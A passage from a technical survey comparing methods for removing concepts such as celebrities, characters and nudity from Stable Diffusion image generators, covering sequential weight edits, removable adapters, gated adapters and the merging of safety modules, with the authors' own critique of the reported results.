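The squared length of this change is 1.5. Each edit alone would contribute 0.5, for a total of 1.0. The remaining 0.5 comes from overlap, because both edits push the output towards $e_3$.

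With $N$ such edits and a prompt that has a component $a$ along every target, the squared change is

$$a^2(N^2+N)\quad\text{compared with}\quad 2Na^2\ \text{without overlap}$$

After 100 edits, that is $10{,}100\,a^2$ compared with $200\,a^2$, about fifty times as much. Overlap can also make the change smaller. For the prompt $(0.5,-0.5,b)$, the pushes towards $e_3$ cancel, and the squared change is only 0.5. But the text vectors for famous people's names probably have a lot in common, so a prompt that resembles one name may well resemble many.

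A developer can remove the overlap by subtracting from $\Delta_2$ the part that lies along the output direction of $\Delta_1$. The push $(0,-1,1)$ becomes $(0.5,-1,0.5)$, and the squared change to $c$ falls from 1.5 to 0.875. However, the name $e_2$ now produces $(0.5,0,0.5)$ instead of $(0,0,1)$. This closes only half the distance to the anchor, and part of the new output is what the first celebrity's name used to produce. So a projection that protects unrelated prompts can leave a removal incomplete.

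### CEASE: protecting the anchor

In a preprint from October 2026, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, analyse this build-up for real edits. Their method, CEASE, adds two constraints to SPEED's solver. They write each single-target edit as $\Delta_i=\alpha_i\beta_i^\top$, where $\beta_i$ determines how strongly a prompt triggers the edit and $\alpha_i$ is the direction in which the output then moves. In the toy example, $\beta_1=e_1$ and $\alpha_1=e_3-e_1$. The total squared change to a prompt is

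$$\Big\lVert\sum_i\Delta_i c\Big\rVert_2^2=\sum_{i,j}(\beta_i^\top c)\,(\alpha_i^\top\alpha_j)\,(\beta_j^\top c)$$

For a prompt unrelated to any removed concept, the whole sum is interference. For a removed concept, Wu and colleagues subtract from the sum the squared change that the concept's own edit was meant to make.

They then split the prompt into a part along the anchor $c_*$ and a perpendicular remainder, $c=s\,c_*+c_\perp$, so that

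$$\beta_i^\top c=s\,(\beta_i^\top c_*)+\beta_i^\top c_\perp$$

Multiplying this out gives terms from the anchor part alone, terms from the remainder alone, and terms from the two together. If the anchor doesn't trigger any of the edits, $\beta_i^\top c_*$ is zero and only the terms from the remainder alone are left.

In the toy example, the edits leave the anchor's output unchanged because the anchor is perpendicular to both names. In a real text encoder, the vectors for "person" and a person's name probably overlap. Take a celebrity at $(0.6,0.8)$ and an anchor at $(1,0)$, again with $W$ as the identity. The smallest edit that redirects the celebrity to the anchor's original output also shifts the anchor's own output by $0.6\times(0.4,-0.8)=(0.24,-0.48)$, about half the anchor's length. The next edit then redirects its celebrity to this shifted "person" output, and the edit after that redirects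 to an output that has shifted again.

CEASE therefore requires $\Delta_i c_*=0$ for every edit, which keeps the anchor unchanged. In this example, the edit can then respond only to the 0.8 component that the name doesn't share with the anchor. It has to respond to that component more strongly, with a factor of 1.25 instead of 0.8, so other prompts that contain the component change more. The celebrity's name still maps exactly to the anchor.

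The other constraint deals with overlap between output directions. CEASE sums all past edits, finds the main directions in which they have moved outputs, and removes those directions from the new edit. It does this only when past edits already affect the new target substantially. Storing only the sum saves memory, but if two past edits cancel each other, their directions disappear from the sum.

### One hundred celebrities

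Wu and colleagues removed 100 celebrities one at a time from Stable Diffusion 1.4, always with "person" as the anchor, and kept another 100 for comparison. They used a vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-7B, to identify the person in each picture. To check the effect on other content, they also generated pictures from 1,000 captions in COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, and measured the FID between those pictures and the original model's.

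| Method | Removed celebrities recognised | Retained celebrities recognised | CLIP score, unrelated captions | FID, unrelated captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 88.0% | 70.6% | 26.52 | 0 |
| ESD | 23.0% | 12.9% | 21.96 | 61.5 |
| Concept Ablation | 0.0% | 0.0% | 24.26 | 50.7 |
| Sculpting Memory | 1.0% | 0.3% | 25.26 | 47.5 |
| Gradient projection | 0.0% | 0.0% | 14.15 | 303.9 |
| UCE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 13.15 | 241.4 |
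| SPEED | 0.3% | 54.4% | 22.14 | 107.2 |
| CEASE | 3.5% | 65.9% | 26.24 | 46.2 |

UCE gets a perfect removal score only because the edited model draws noise for every prompt. Models edited with Concept Ablation or Sculpting Memory still draw ordinary scenes fairly well, but the judge could recognise almost none of the celebrities they were meant to keep. A test on ordinary captions alone would have missed this loss.

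CEASE comes close to the original model on retained celebrities and unrelated captions. After removal, slightly more celebrities remain recognisable with CEASE than with SPEED, though SPEED's low figure is partly due to incoherent pictures. CEASE takes about 13 seconds per request on one H100 processor. Removing the same celebrities in five random orders gave nearly identical results.

CEASE was less thorough with instances, meaning particular objects and characters. After 100 removals, a CLIP-based classifier still recognised 11.8 per cent of pictures of removed instances, about twice as many as with SPEED (5.7 per cent). An 11.8 per cent failure rate is high when a rights holder has asked for a character's removal. The classifier recognised retained instances 71.0 per cent of the time, down from 78.6 per cent before the edits.

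Wu and colleagues didn't measure recognition for artistic styles. The CLIP score fell from 28.3 to 23.4 for removed styles and from 28.2 to 25.7 for retained ones, which suggests some selectivity but doesn't show how often a viewer would still recognise a removed artist. They also claim that CEASE cut the FID on unrelated captions by 73 per cent against the strongest earlier method. That is true of the comparison with SPEED, which had an FID of 188.8 against 50.3 for CEASE, but Sculpting Memory had a lower FID than either, at 42.5.

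In this test, the anchor constraint alone provides nearly all of the benefit, so a developer could leave out the projection away from past edits and lose very little. Without either constraint, the method is the same as SPEED and has a CLIP score of 22.14 on unrelated captions. The score rises to 25.54 with only the projection, 26.23 with only the anchor constraint and 26.24 with both. Recognition of retained celebrities is 63.7 per cent with only the projection, 65.2 per cent with only the anchor constraint and 65.9 per cent with both.

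### Where the evidence for CEASE is weaker

The results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 resemble those on 1.4, but version 2.1, which has a different text encoder, is another matter. After 100 celebrity removals on version 2.1:

| Method | Removed celebrities recognised | Retained celebrities recognised | CLIP score, unrelated captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 88.8% | 75.6% | 26.32 |
| SPEED | 12.2% | 72.0% | 26.12 |
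| CEASE | 34.2% | 69.6% | 26.14 |

On this version, SPEED looks like the better choice for celebrities. It removes far more of the targeted celebrities and keeps slightly more of the others recognisable, although CEASE has a somewhat lower FID. SPEED hardly damages ordinary pictures here, so CEASE had little interference to prevent, and its extra constraints may only have made the edits too weak. Among the instances removed from version 2.1, 47.7 per cent were still recognisable after CEASE, down from 74.3 per cent in the original model.

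The decomposition led to a constraint that helps SPEED on versions 1.4 and 1.5, but it doesn't fully explain why models collapse. Wu and colleagues measured interference directly in the value matrices. On unrelated captions, it rose steadily with SPEED as the edits continued, and CEASE kept it lower. But UCE finished with slightly less interference than CEASE, even though it produced far worse pictures. (Their chart shows UCE's curve above CEASE's because it doubles UCE's values, which they disclose.) The measurement leaves out the key matrices, which UCE also edits, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it can't rank methods by picture quality.

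Tests on newer generators are limited. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) says UCE works on any architecture with linear cross-attention projections. Li and colleagues adapted SPEED to Stable Diffusion 3, a transformer-based model, and showed sample images in which it removed one concept and preserved others. Wu and colleagues tested only the Stable Diffusion family and left models such as FLUX for future work.

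### The dispute over a shared anchor

CEASE maps every celebrity to the same anchor, "person", and then protects that anchor. George and colleagues, by contrast, designed LACU to avoid fixed anchors, which they blame for oversized changes. In their experiments, the fixed-anchor version of LACU drew 88 per cent of both related and unrelated concepts correctly after one removal, about as many as the other versions. After five removals, both figures had dropped to 57 per cent.

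Lee and colleagues found that when two concepts have the same anchor, removing either one changes the weights in much the same way. They see this as a possible advantage of sharing an anchor, because it may confine the changes to a smaller part of the model than separate anchors would.

The toy example shows why this could also be a disadvantage, since similar changes reinforce each other. If $e_1$ goes to $e_3$ but $e_2$ goes to a perpendicular anchor $e_4$, the squared change to a prompt with 0.5 along each target is 1.0, compared with 1.5 when both go to $e_3$. The weights move a distance of 2 in both cases, so a developer who tracked only parameter drift, as Lee and colleagues do, would see no difference.

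These findings are compatible if they concern different parts of the product in Wu and colleagues' formula. A nearby substitute shortens each $\alpha_i$, which makes every term smaller. Separate anchors can reduce the overlap between edits, which makes $\alpha_i^\top\alpha_j$ smaller. Protecting a shared anchor removes the part of $\beta_i^\top c$ that comes from the anchor. In principle, a developer could do all three.

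The case against sharing an anchor is therefore weaker than George and colleagues suggest, at least if the anchor stays fixed. Their fixed-anchor version had no constraint to hold the anchor in place, and CEASE's ablation shows how much such a constraint can matter. But Wu and colleagues never tried separate anchors. A direct test would run the same 100 edits twice with the same solver, once with a protected shared anchor and once with separate, nearby anchors.

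For now, a shared anchor is easier to manage for similar requests, such as a series of celebrities. It is a poor choice when the anchor itself might later need to be removed. "Object" is also a vague replacement for a hundred unrelated things, which might be one reason CEASE did worse on instances.

### Why gradient projection collapsed

Gradient projection helped preserve other concepts when Lee and colleagues removed twelve and when George and colleagues removed ten. But it produced some of the worst pictures of any method in Wu and colleagues' celebrity test.

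The comparison with plain Concept Ablation doesn't isolate the effect of gradient projection. Projection is supposed to reduce that method's side effects, but the CLIP score on unrelated captions was 14.15 with projection and 24.26 without it. Wu and colleagues trained the version with projection for 2,000 steps per celebrity and plain Concept Ablation for only 100, or 200,000 steps compared with 10,000 over the whole series. The learning rates also differed, so step counts alone don't show how much harder they trained the version with projection.

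Results for styles give some support to overtraining as the cause. Wu and colleagues used 1,000 steps per style, half as many as for celebrities, and the CLIP score on version 1.4 was 23.56. On version 2.1, however, the score was only 13.74, so using fewer steps didn't prevent a collapse there.

Another weakness, which would matter more in a long series, is that the method protects only the current target's neighbours. During the fiftieth removal, the first celebrity's neighbours, the anchor and ordinary scenes are unprotected unless they happen to be on the new list. The damage from a dozen removals might be tolerable, but it could build up much more over a hundred. Wu and colleagues show this method's pictures only after the hundredth removal, so it isn't clear when they began to deteriorate. A fairer comparison would stop training every method at the same removal accuracy and also test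 the models after 12, 25 and 50 requests.

### Starting again from the original weights

Since a direct edit takes only seconds, an operator may be able to start again from the original weights for each new request instead of editing the latest model. It would keep a list of every concept it has removed, add the new one, and solve for all of them at once. With fine-tuning, starting again takes much longer as the list grows. Li and colleagues removed 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in a single edit, which took 2.1 seconds with UCE and 5.0 seconds with SPEED. Concept Ablation, a fine-tuning method, took 9,000 seconds, or two and a half hours.

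Comparing their results with those of Wu and colleagues gives a rough idea of what editing in sequence costs:

| Method | How the 100 celebrities were removed | CLIP score, unrelated captions | FID, unrelated captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | Together | 13.49 | 185.5 |
| UCE | One at a time | 13.15 | 241.4 |
| SPEED | Together | 26.22 | 45.0 |
| SPEED | One at a time | 22.14 | 107.2 |
| CEASE | One at a time | 26.24 | 46.2 |

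Both teams used 1,000 COCO captions and the same sampling settings, and their unedited models scored almost the same. The teams used different face recognisers, so their recognition rates aren't directly comparable. By SPEED's own measure, its joint edit left 5.9 per cent of the removed celebrities recognisable. Of the other celebrities, 85.5 per cent were still recognisable, compared with 89.7 per cent in the original model.

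UCE fails whether it removes the celebrities together or one at a time, so repeated editing can't be the main reason it collapses in this test. SPEED does much worse when it removes them one at a time, and CEASE brings the result back to about the level of SPEED's joint edit. Solving again from scratch therefore seems to work about as well as CEASE, and is simpler, if the operator still has the original weights. It also makes a ban easy to withdraw, because the operator can delete the name from the list and solve again.

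Restarting from the original weights isn't always practical. A company that builds on somebody else's edited model may never have had them, and a developer that has done preference training between two removals would lose that training by going back. In those cases each edit has to build on the last. CEASE has the best published results so far for this kind of editing on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but its longest test had 100 edits, and nobody has shown that it would still work after the thousands of removal requests a popular generator might receive.

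## Adapters that add or restrict one ability at a time

The removal methods described so far change weights that every later update will also use. An operator can instead keep the base model frozen and store each change as a separate adapter, recording its date, reason and test results. If images get worse after a release, the operator can switch off one adapter at a time to find the cause, then replace the faulty one without retraining anything else.

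Adapters stored separately still affect one another when an operator loads several at once, because they act on the same layers and each layer passes on the combined result. Anyone with the published base weights can leave out a restricting adapter, so this kind of safeguard is mainly useful on a hosted service.

### Learning new subjects in sequence

Many adapters add the ability to draw a particular subject, such as a face or a pet, in new scenes, using a few photographs supplied by the user. In *Continual Diffusion*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2023) taught Stable Diffusion to draw ten celebrities, one after another, from at least 15 photographs each. When they used Custom Diffusion, an earlier method that fine-tunes the key and value matrices of cross-attention, the model trained on all ten drew the tenth person when asked for the sixth.

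A separate adapter for each person would prevent this overwriting, and a program can load two adapters at once. Smith and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they reject this solution because a user may want a grandparent and a new pet in the same picture. But their results do show that combining separately learned subjects is hard. One variant of Custom Diffusion, which learns each person separately and then merges the weights, did reasonably well with five faces but failed with ten.

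Their own method, C-LoRA, trains a new LoRA adapter for each subject on top of all the earlier ones. After $t$ subjects, a key or value matrix is

$$W_t=W_0+\sum_{s=1}^{t}B_sA_s$$

While training adapter $t$, the program adds a penalty for changing weights that earlier adapters have already changed:

$$L_{\text{forget}}=\Big\lVert\,\Big|\sum_{s=1}^{t-1}B_sA_s\Big|\odot B_tA_t\Big\rVert_F^2$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry, and the outer bars with the subscript $F$ add up the squares of all the entries. Suppose the earlier adapters have changed one weight by 0.5 and another by 0.01, and the new adapter would change both by 0.2. The penalty is $(0.5\times0.2)^2=0.01$ for the first weight and $(0.01\times0.2)^2=0.000004$ for the second, so training favours changing the second weight, which the earlier adapters barely changed. The penalty uses the old adapters,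 so the program does not need the old photographs.

The formula adds up earlier adapters' changes to each weight, so opposite changes cancel. If two adapters changed a weight by +0.3 and −0.3, the sum is zero and the formula treats the weight as free to change, although both subjects depend on it. The penalty also covers only what earlier adapters changed, so it does not protect a safeguard in the base weights.

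C-LoRA also refers to each person by a made-up word with a random starting vector, and leaves the word "person" out of the training prompts. When the prompts included that word, later faces overwrote many of the earlier ones.

The table below shows how far the pictures were from the training photographs after the model had learned all ten subjects (lower is better). Smith and colleagues measured this by comparing CLIP's image features for the two sets. The middle column shows how much the pictures of earlier faces changed as the model learned later ones.

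| Method | Distance, ten faces | Change in earlier faces | Distance, ten waterfalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-LoRA | 2.04 | 0.32 | 2.82 |
| Textual Inversion | 2.98 | 0.00 | 3.84 |
| ZipLoRA | 3.25 | 0.27 | 3.24 |
| Custom Diffusion with elastic weight consolidation | 4.64 | 2.95 | 4.61 |
| Plain LoRA in sequence | 5.57 | 3.96 | 4.44 |
| Custom Diffusion in sequence | 7.72 | 7.08 | 5.04 |
| Custom Diffusion, merged | 8.89 | 6.78 | 7.59 |
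| Replay of generated pictures | 17.34 | 11.91 | 14.83 |

Textual Inversion learns only a new word vector and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, so it forgets nothing but captures faces less well. ZipLoRA combines separately trained adapters. Its inventors designed it to join one subject with one style, and Smith and colleagues wrote their own version for this test, so its score may understate how well it can perform. Replay did worst in this test, where flaws in the early generated pictures entered the training data for later rounds and grew, although it helped George and colleagues preserve concepts during removals.

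The gap between C-LoRA and plain LoRA may be partly due to the new prompts as well as the penalty. A separate test on image classification isolates the penalty better. Over ten tasks, accuracy was 78.2 per cent with the penalty and 72.9 per cent without it.

C-LoRA doesn't scale well to many subjects. Over a sequence of 50 faces and landmarks, it performed worse than Textual Inversion, and Smith and colleagues warn against using it for 50 or 100 faces. This is to be expected, since its penalty leaves fewer free weights after each subject. It also had trouble putting two similar-looking people in one picture.

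The adapters form a stack, so removing one can affect those trained after it. An operator can subtract the third adapter's $B_3A_3$, but adapters four to ten were all trained with it in place. The penalty should limit the damage because it steers adapters towards different weights, though the operator would still have to test the result as a new model.

### Removing a concept with two vectors per layer

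Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, use adapters to take abilities away. Each adapter removes one concept, and they train it on the base model without any other adapter present. In every linear and convolutional layer of the denoising network, they leave the weights $W$ alone and train two vectors, $r$ and $s$:

$$y=Wx+(r^\top x)\,s$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input and $y$ its output. The product $r^\top x$ is a single number that measures how strongly the input matches the unwanted pattern, and $s$ is the correction to add. This is LoRA at rank 1. For a 1280 by 1280 matrix it takes 2,560 numbers, or one for every 640 in the matrix. When Lyu and colleagues removed Mickey Mouse from Stable Diffusion 1.4, ranks of 2, 4 and 8 worked no better than rank 1.

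Training needs no pictures collected for the purpose. The frozen model estimates the noise for the unwanted concept and for an anchor, by default the empty prompt. The adapted model then learns to give this estimate when a prompt names the concept:

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}=\epsilon_{\text{anchor}}-\eta\,(\epsilon_{\text{concept}}-\epsilon_{\text{anchor}})$$

If one number in the estimate is 0.5 for "Snoopy" and 0.2 for the empty prompt, and $\eta$ is 1, the target is −0.1. The adapter therefore moves the estimate past the anchor's 0.2 and pushes the picture away from Snoopy.

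A second part of the loss protects other concepts by training the adapted model to match the frozen one on random text vectors. The program draws a vector $c$ with probability proportional to $(1-|\cos(c,c_{\text{concept}})|)^\alpha$, so it rarely draws vectors close to the concept being removed. Unlike UCE and SPEED, this method doesn't require the developer to list what to keep. But concepts closely related to the removed one get the least protection, and Lyu and colleagues show that images of Minnie Mouse deteriorate after the removal of Mickey.

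At generation time, the program sets each adapter's strength from the prompt. It computes the cosine similarity between the CLIP text vectors of the concept's name and the prompt, and also the share of the name's tokens (words or parts of words) that appear in the prompt. The larger number becomes the strength $\gamma_c$. For "The swirling night sky above the village, in the style of Van Gogh", the similarity to "Van Gogh" is only 0.46, but both words are there, so the adapter runs at full strength. With several adapters loaded, the layer computes

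$$y=Wx+\sum_c\gamma_c\,(r_c^\top x)\,s_c$$

This rule depends heavily on names. If a prompt describes Van Gogh's paintings without naming him, only the similarity score can trigger the adapter, so the ban may run at half strength or less. A prompt for the actor Mickey Rourke would fully trigger the adapter for Mickey Mouse because it contains the name "Mickey". Lyu and colleagues report a related failure, in which the adapter altered pictures for prompts that mentioned Mickey even though the original model hadn't drawn the character.

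The adapters preserve other concepts better than ESD and Concept Ablation do. After Snoopy was removed from version 1.4, the FID between the new and original pictures of Pikachu was 18.6 for the adapters, 72.2 for ESD and 71.2 for Concept Ablation. After two more removals, it was 33.2 for the adapters, 137.2 for ESD and 102.8 for Concept Ablation.

The evidence that the concepts are gone is weaker. Lyu and colleagues used CLIP to classify each picture as closer to the removed concept or to the anchor. For Mickey, CLIP matched 78.9 per cent of pictures to the anchor when the adapter had neither the protective loss nor the prompt-dependent strength, but only 13.5 per cent when it had both. They argue from sample pictures that the character is gone in either case and that the difference comes from the backgrounds. That may be right, since the anchor is an empty prompt, which describes nothing,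 and CLIP may match any cartoon animal more closely to "Mickey". A rights holder would still want a direct test of whether Mickey is in the picture.

### What an adapter costs, and where else it works

Lyu and colleagues report that training one adapter takes about 1.2 hours on an A100 processor, compared with 0.7 hours per concept for ESD and 0.4 for Concept Ablation. The adapter is therefore the slowest of the three for a single model, but a developer can reuse it on other models, whereas Concept Ablation must be repeated for each one. Lyu and colleagues estimate that removing 20 concepts from five models and generating 60 pictures with each takes 24.5 hours with adapters and 40.25 hours with Concept Ablation.

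Each loaded adapter also slows generation. A picture takes 3 seconds without adapters and 0.15 seconds more for each one, so 20 adapters double the time. For a service that makes a million pictures a day, those 20 adapters add more than 800 processor-hours daily, which soon outweighs any saving in training. The operator could skip adapters whose strength is close to zero for a given prompt, or merge them all into the model's weights. Merging removes the delay, but each adapter then has the same strength for every prompt.

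Adapters can be reused across models because many community models started as copies of Stable Diffusion. Their layers have the same shapes and respond to much the same patterns, so the two vectors still fit. Lyu and colleagues trained adapters on version 1.4 and loaded them, unchanged, into version 1.5 and three popular community models (Chilloutmix, Realistic Vision and Dreamshaper-8). Sample pictures show the unwanted concepts disappearing, though removing cats turned some humanlike cats into people with cat ears.

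An adapter transfers less reliably to a model whose owners have trained it to produce what the adapter removes. On version 1.4, the adapter against nudity cut detected nudity by 85.3 per cent on the benchmark of 4,703 risky prompts. In a community model, it failed to clothe the figures for one such prompt until Lyu and colleagues manually doubled its strength. Operators who install someone else's adapter therefore have to test it again on their own model.

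An adapter trained for Stable Diffusion 1.4 can't be used unchanged in a model whose layers have different shapes. Lyu and colleagues also demonstrate the method on version 2.1 and SDXL, presumably with adapters trained for those models. The newest generators differ even more from version 1.4. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) notes that most removal methods were designed for models like Stable Diffusion 1, and that adapting them to generators trained with a newer objective, called flow matching, takes extra care.

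### Gates that respond to the picture

A prompt may name a banned celebrity and a permitted one together. The strength that Lyu and colleagues compute from the words is the same for the whole picture, so a correction meant for one face can also alter the other. Lee, Lim and Chun (2025), in *Localized Concept Erasure for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, put the switch at each location in the picture instead. (This is a different Lee from the one who removed twelve concepts in a row.)

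Their adapter takes a layer's output $X$ at one location and replaces it with

$$f(X)=(1-g(X))\,X+g(X)\,(PX+b)$$

The gate $g$ lies between 0 and 1. When it is 0, the output stays as it was. When it is 1, the matrix $P$ strips out the main directions in which the target's features vary and keeps only the main directions of the anchor's features. The vector $b$ then moves the result towards the anchor's average. The gate itself is

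$$g(X)=\sigma\big(a\,(\lVert V^\top(X-m)\rVert_2^2-h)\big)$$

where $m$ is the average output for a general prompt such as "a celebrity", and $V$ is the main direction in which the target differs from that average. The gate opens when the squared distance along $V$ exceeds the threshold $h$.

To set the threshold $h$, the program generates pictures of a few similar people whom the model should still be able to draw and records the highest value in each picture. It sets $h$ to the average of these values plus 2.5 times their variance. If the average is 4 and the variance is 0.4, the threshold is 5, so the correction applies at a location that scores 7 but not at one that scores 3. Lee, Lim and Chun choose $a$ large enough that the gate works almost like an on-off switch.

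The method needs no training in the usual sense, because the program computes all these quantities from a few generated pictures. Lee, Lim and Chun report that handling one celebrity takes about two minutes on an A6000 processor and requires storing 100,000 numbers, or 0.011 per cent of the size of Stable Diffusion 1.4.

They removed 50 celebrities from that version and tested it on 600 prompts, each naming one removed celebrity and one it should still depict. They used only prompts for which an automatic recogniser had identified the faces in the original model's pictures with near-total confidence. MACE, a 2024 method, also trains a separate LoRA for each concept but then combines them.

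| Method | Removed celebrity recognised | Other celebrity recognised |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 17.2% | 13.2% |
| UCE | 0.0% | 20.7% |
| MACE | 9.5% | 81.8% |
| Gated adapters with the gate always open | 0.7% | 74.8% |
| Gated adapters | 1.2% | 95.2% |

The gate raises the result for the other celebrity by about 20 points and makes removal half a point worse. When Lee, Lim and Chun doubled the gate's threshold multiplier from 2.5 to 5, the other celebrity was recognisable in 97.8 per cent of pictures, but the removed one was also recognisable in 6.5 per cent.

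Lee, Lim and Chun's choice of anchor bears on the dispute about whether removed concepts can share one. When "a person" was the anchor for everybody, 9.7 per cent of removed celebrities stayed recognisable. They reduced this to 1.2 per cent by asking a language model for related concepts and averaging the three least similar to the target. They used three because a single concept might itself appear in the picture. A generic anchor therefore seems to leave too much of the original face when used with a gated adapter. CEASE did well with "person" on version 1.4, but it edits how the model processes a name, not the features of the face.

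When a model has several gated adapters, the program applies only the one whose gate is most open at each location. This avoids the interference caused by summing adapters, but it could fail when two bans apply to the same location. If a prompt asks for a banned celebrity in a banned painter's style, the face needs both corrections but gets only one. Lee, Lim and Chun removed 50 celebrities, 12 words for nudity and 100 artistic styles in separate experiments, so they didn't test this case.

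The adapters reduced the number of nude body parts detected on the benchmark of 4,703 prompts from 743 in the original model to 8, compared with 111 for MACE. They were less secure against deliberate attack. UnlearnDiff, a program that searches for prompts that bring removed content back, succeeded in 39 per cent of its attempts, though this was the lowest rate among the methods compared.

A gate can also open for a person it was not meant to affect. When Lee, Lim and Chun set the threshold using dissimilar concepts instead of similar ones, recognition of the other celebrity fell from 95.2 to 90.5 per cent. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that localised removal can weaken related concepts more generally, and adds explicit protection for them.

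### Adding a ban and lifting it

Suppose a hosted service runs Stable Diffusion 1.4 with adapters that block Snoopy and Mickey, and the owner of Spongebob asks for that character to be blocked too. The operator trains a Spongebob adapter on the base model and tests it alone, then together with the other two. The release record lists the base model, the three adapter files and their strength settings. A year later the owner grants a licence, so the operator removes the Spongebob file and keeps the two earlier adapters.

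Lyu and colleagues measured two adapters and then three, so their experiments include both states. The table shows the effect of adding a ban when read from left to right, and of lifting one when read from right to left.

| Measurement on Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Snoopy and Mickey banned | Spongebob banned too |
|---|---|---|
| Spongebob prompts: CLIP score for "Spongebob" | 72.3 | 51.3 |
| Snoopy prompts: pictures CLIP assigns to the anchor | 20.6% | 25.8% |
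| Mickey prompts: pictures CLIP assigns to the anchor | 39.5% | 44.5% |
| Pikachu: FID from the original pictures | 26.7 | 33.2 |
| Legislator: FID from the original pictures | 16.0 | 20.7 |

Lifting the ban almost completely restores the model's ability to draw Spongebob. The original model scored 73.0 on the same scale, which is different from the scale of the CLIP scores in earlier sections. The operator has to retest more than Spongebob, as the other rows show. The Spongebob adapter had slightly strengthened the bans on Snoopy and Mickey, so those bans are slightly weaker without it. It had also altered pictures of legislators, an unrelated subject.

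A ban trained into the shared weights is harder to lift than one in an adapter. For example, a weight might start at 1.0, rise to 1.3 with the first ban, and settle at 1.1 when the developer trains a second ban from there. Subtracting the first ban's 0.3 would then give 0.8, a value that neither training run produced and nobody has tested. With adapters, the developer trains each ban from 1.0, and the two might add 0.3 and 0.1. Loading both gives 1.4, which is untested, but removing the first leaves 1.1, which the developer tested when the second ban was alone. Adapters therefore still create untested combinations, but these arise when the operator adds a ban and would be testing anyway.

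Without a stored weight difference to subtract, the developer of a fine-tuned model can lift a ban by returning to the weights from before it and repeating every later update. The developer can also teach the model the concept again from pictures, but this requires suitable examples and may weaken the other bans. Direct weight edits are an exception, as long as the operator can recompute the edits from the original weights.

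A ban that is easy to lift becomes a weakness once the weights are public. Lee, Lim and Chun criticise filters and guidance methods because users can disable them, but a user who has the base model can leave out Lee, Lim and Chun's own gated adapter just as easily. A developer using the adapters of Lyu and colleagues can fix the strength and add $s\,r^\top$ to the weights before publishing them. Users then have no separate file to leave out, but the ban no longer adjusts to the prompt, and the developer can no longer lift it by deleting a file.

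## Combining safety modules and written policies

An operator that stores every ban as a separate adapter may end up with dozens of them, and every image has to comply with all the bans. Loading the adapters together accumulates their side effects as well as their bans. Gated adapters avoid this by applying only one correction at each location, but most modules have no gate. The operator can instead merge the modules into a single change to the weights, but the result depends heavily on how the merge is calculated.

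### Adding and averaging

Take six modules that each change one weight by 0.6, which is just enough for the ban to work. They may all change different weights, or they may all change the same one:

| Way of combining | Six different weights | The same weight |
|---|---|---|
| Adding | 0.6 each | 3.6 |
| Averaging | 0.1 each | 0.6 |
| TIES merging | 0.6 each | 0.6 |

Adding the modules' weight changes together works when each module changes different weights. Where they overlap, the sum is far larger than any ban needs, and it degrades images unrelated to the bans. Averaging avoids this, but with six modules, a change that only one of them makes shrinks to a sixth of its size, and that ban probably fails. TIES merging keeps a change of 0.6 at 0.6 whether one module makes it or all six do. But when modules push a weight in opposite directions, it drops the changes on the side with the smaller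 total, which may weaken the bans that relied on them.

Dilution also affects safeguards that don't change the model's weights. *When Safety Collides* (Xiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested guidance that steers Stable Diffusion 1.5 away from a list of harmful words during image generation. Without guidance, 67.2 per cent of the images for sexual prompts were harmful. Guidance against sexual content alone cut this to 3.2 per cent, but guidance against all categories of harm together cut it only to 48.8 per cent. Guidance against hate alone raised it to 72.4 per cent. Adding a category to the list can therefore weaken a safeguard that used to work.

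### One expert for each kind of harm

*AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trains a separate LoRA adapter against each of seven kinds of harm and merges the adapters. Liu and colleagues first posted the work in December 2024 as *SafetyDPO*, the name Lei and colleagues used when they compared the method with their personal profiles.

The categories are hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and illegal activity, and they contain 723 concepts in total, such as "blood" or "knife". As with the Sage dataset, a language model writes matched harmful and harmless prompts for each concept, but here the generator being aligned generates the images. The resulting dataset, CoProV2, has 23,690 pairs, of which 8,000 are for testing. It reuses the concepts of an older dataset, CoPro, whose prompts were often too mild. Inappropriate images resulted from 23 per cent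 of the CoPro prompts, compared with 43 per cent of the CoProV2 prompts.

Each expert learns through Diffusion-DPO. Let $p^U$ be the harmful (unsafe) prompt and $p^S$ its harmless version, and let $x^U$ and $x^S$ be the two pictures. The loss is

$$L=L_{\text{DPO}}(x^S\succ x^U\mid p^U)+L_{\text{DPO}}(x^S\succ x^U\mid p^S)$$

where $x^S\succ x^U$ means that the harmless picture is the preferred one. The term with $p^U$ trains the expert to respond to a harmful prompt with the matching harmless picture. The term with $p^S$ stops it from learning to ignore prompts in general. When Liu and colleagues left out the $p^S$ term on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the CLIP score on ordinary captions fell from 32.3 to 30.8. Safety suffered too, with 16 per cent of pictures for harmful prompts inappropriate instead of 7 per cent.

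Language models usually refuse harmful requests, and the nearest equivalent for an image generator would be a black picture. Training on pairs in which a black picture was preferred to a harmful one left 21 per cent of pictures inappropriate and made ordinary pictures worse. A black picture differs from the harmful one in every respect, so the model can't learn from the comparison which part was the problem.

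Liu and colleagues use separate experts because context decides whether a picture is harmful. Knives in a kitchen are fine, but a knife in a scene of harassment is not, and a single adapter would have to learn all such distinctions at once. When they did train a single adapter on everything, it left about 20 per cent of pictures inappropriate, averaged over the seven categories. (The paper prints 16 per cent, which can't be right, because six of the seven figures are higher and the other is equal.)

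Each expert made pictures safer in all seven categories, not just its own. The hate expert did best overall, leaving 14 per cent of pictures inappropriate. On self-harm prompts it left 16 per cent inappropriate, compared with 25 per cent for the self-harm expert. Liu and colleagues suggest that the categories share visual features such as blood.

### Choosing an expert for each neuron

A LoRA adapter computes many intermediate numbers, which Liu and colleagues treat as the outputs of neurons. All seven experts have the same structure, so each neuron exists in seven versions. Co-Merge, their merging method, keeps one version and drops the other six:

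1. Sample 100 harmful prompts, spread evenly over the categories.
2. Run every prompt through the generator with each expert loaded on its own.
3. For each neuron and prompt, note which expert's version has the largest output, ignoring its sign.
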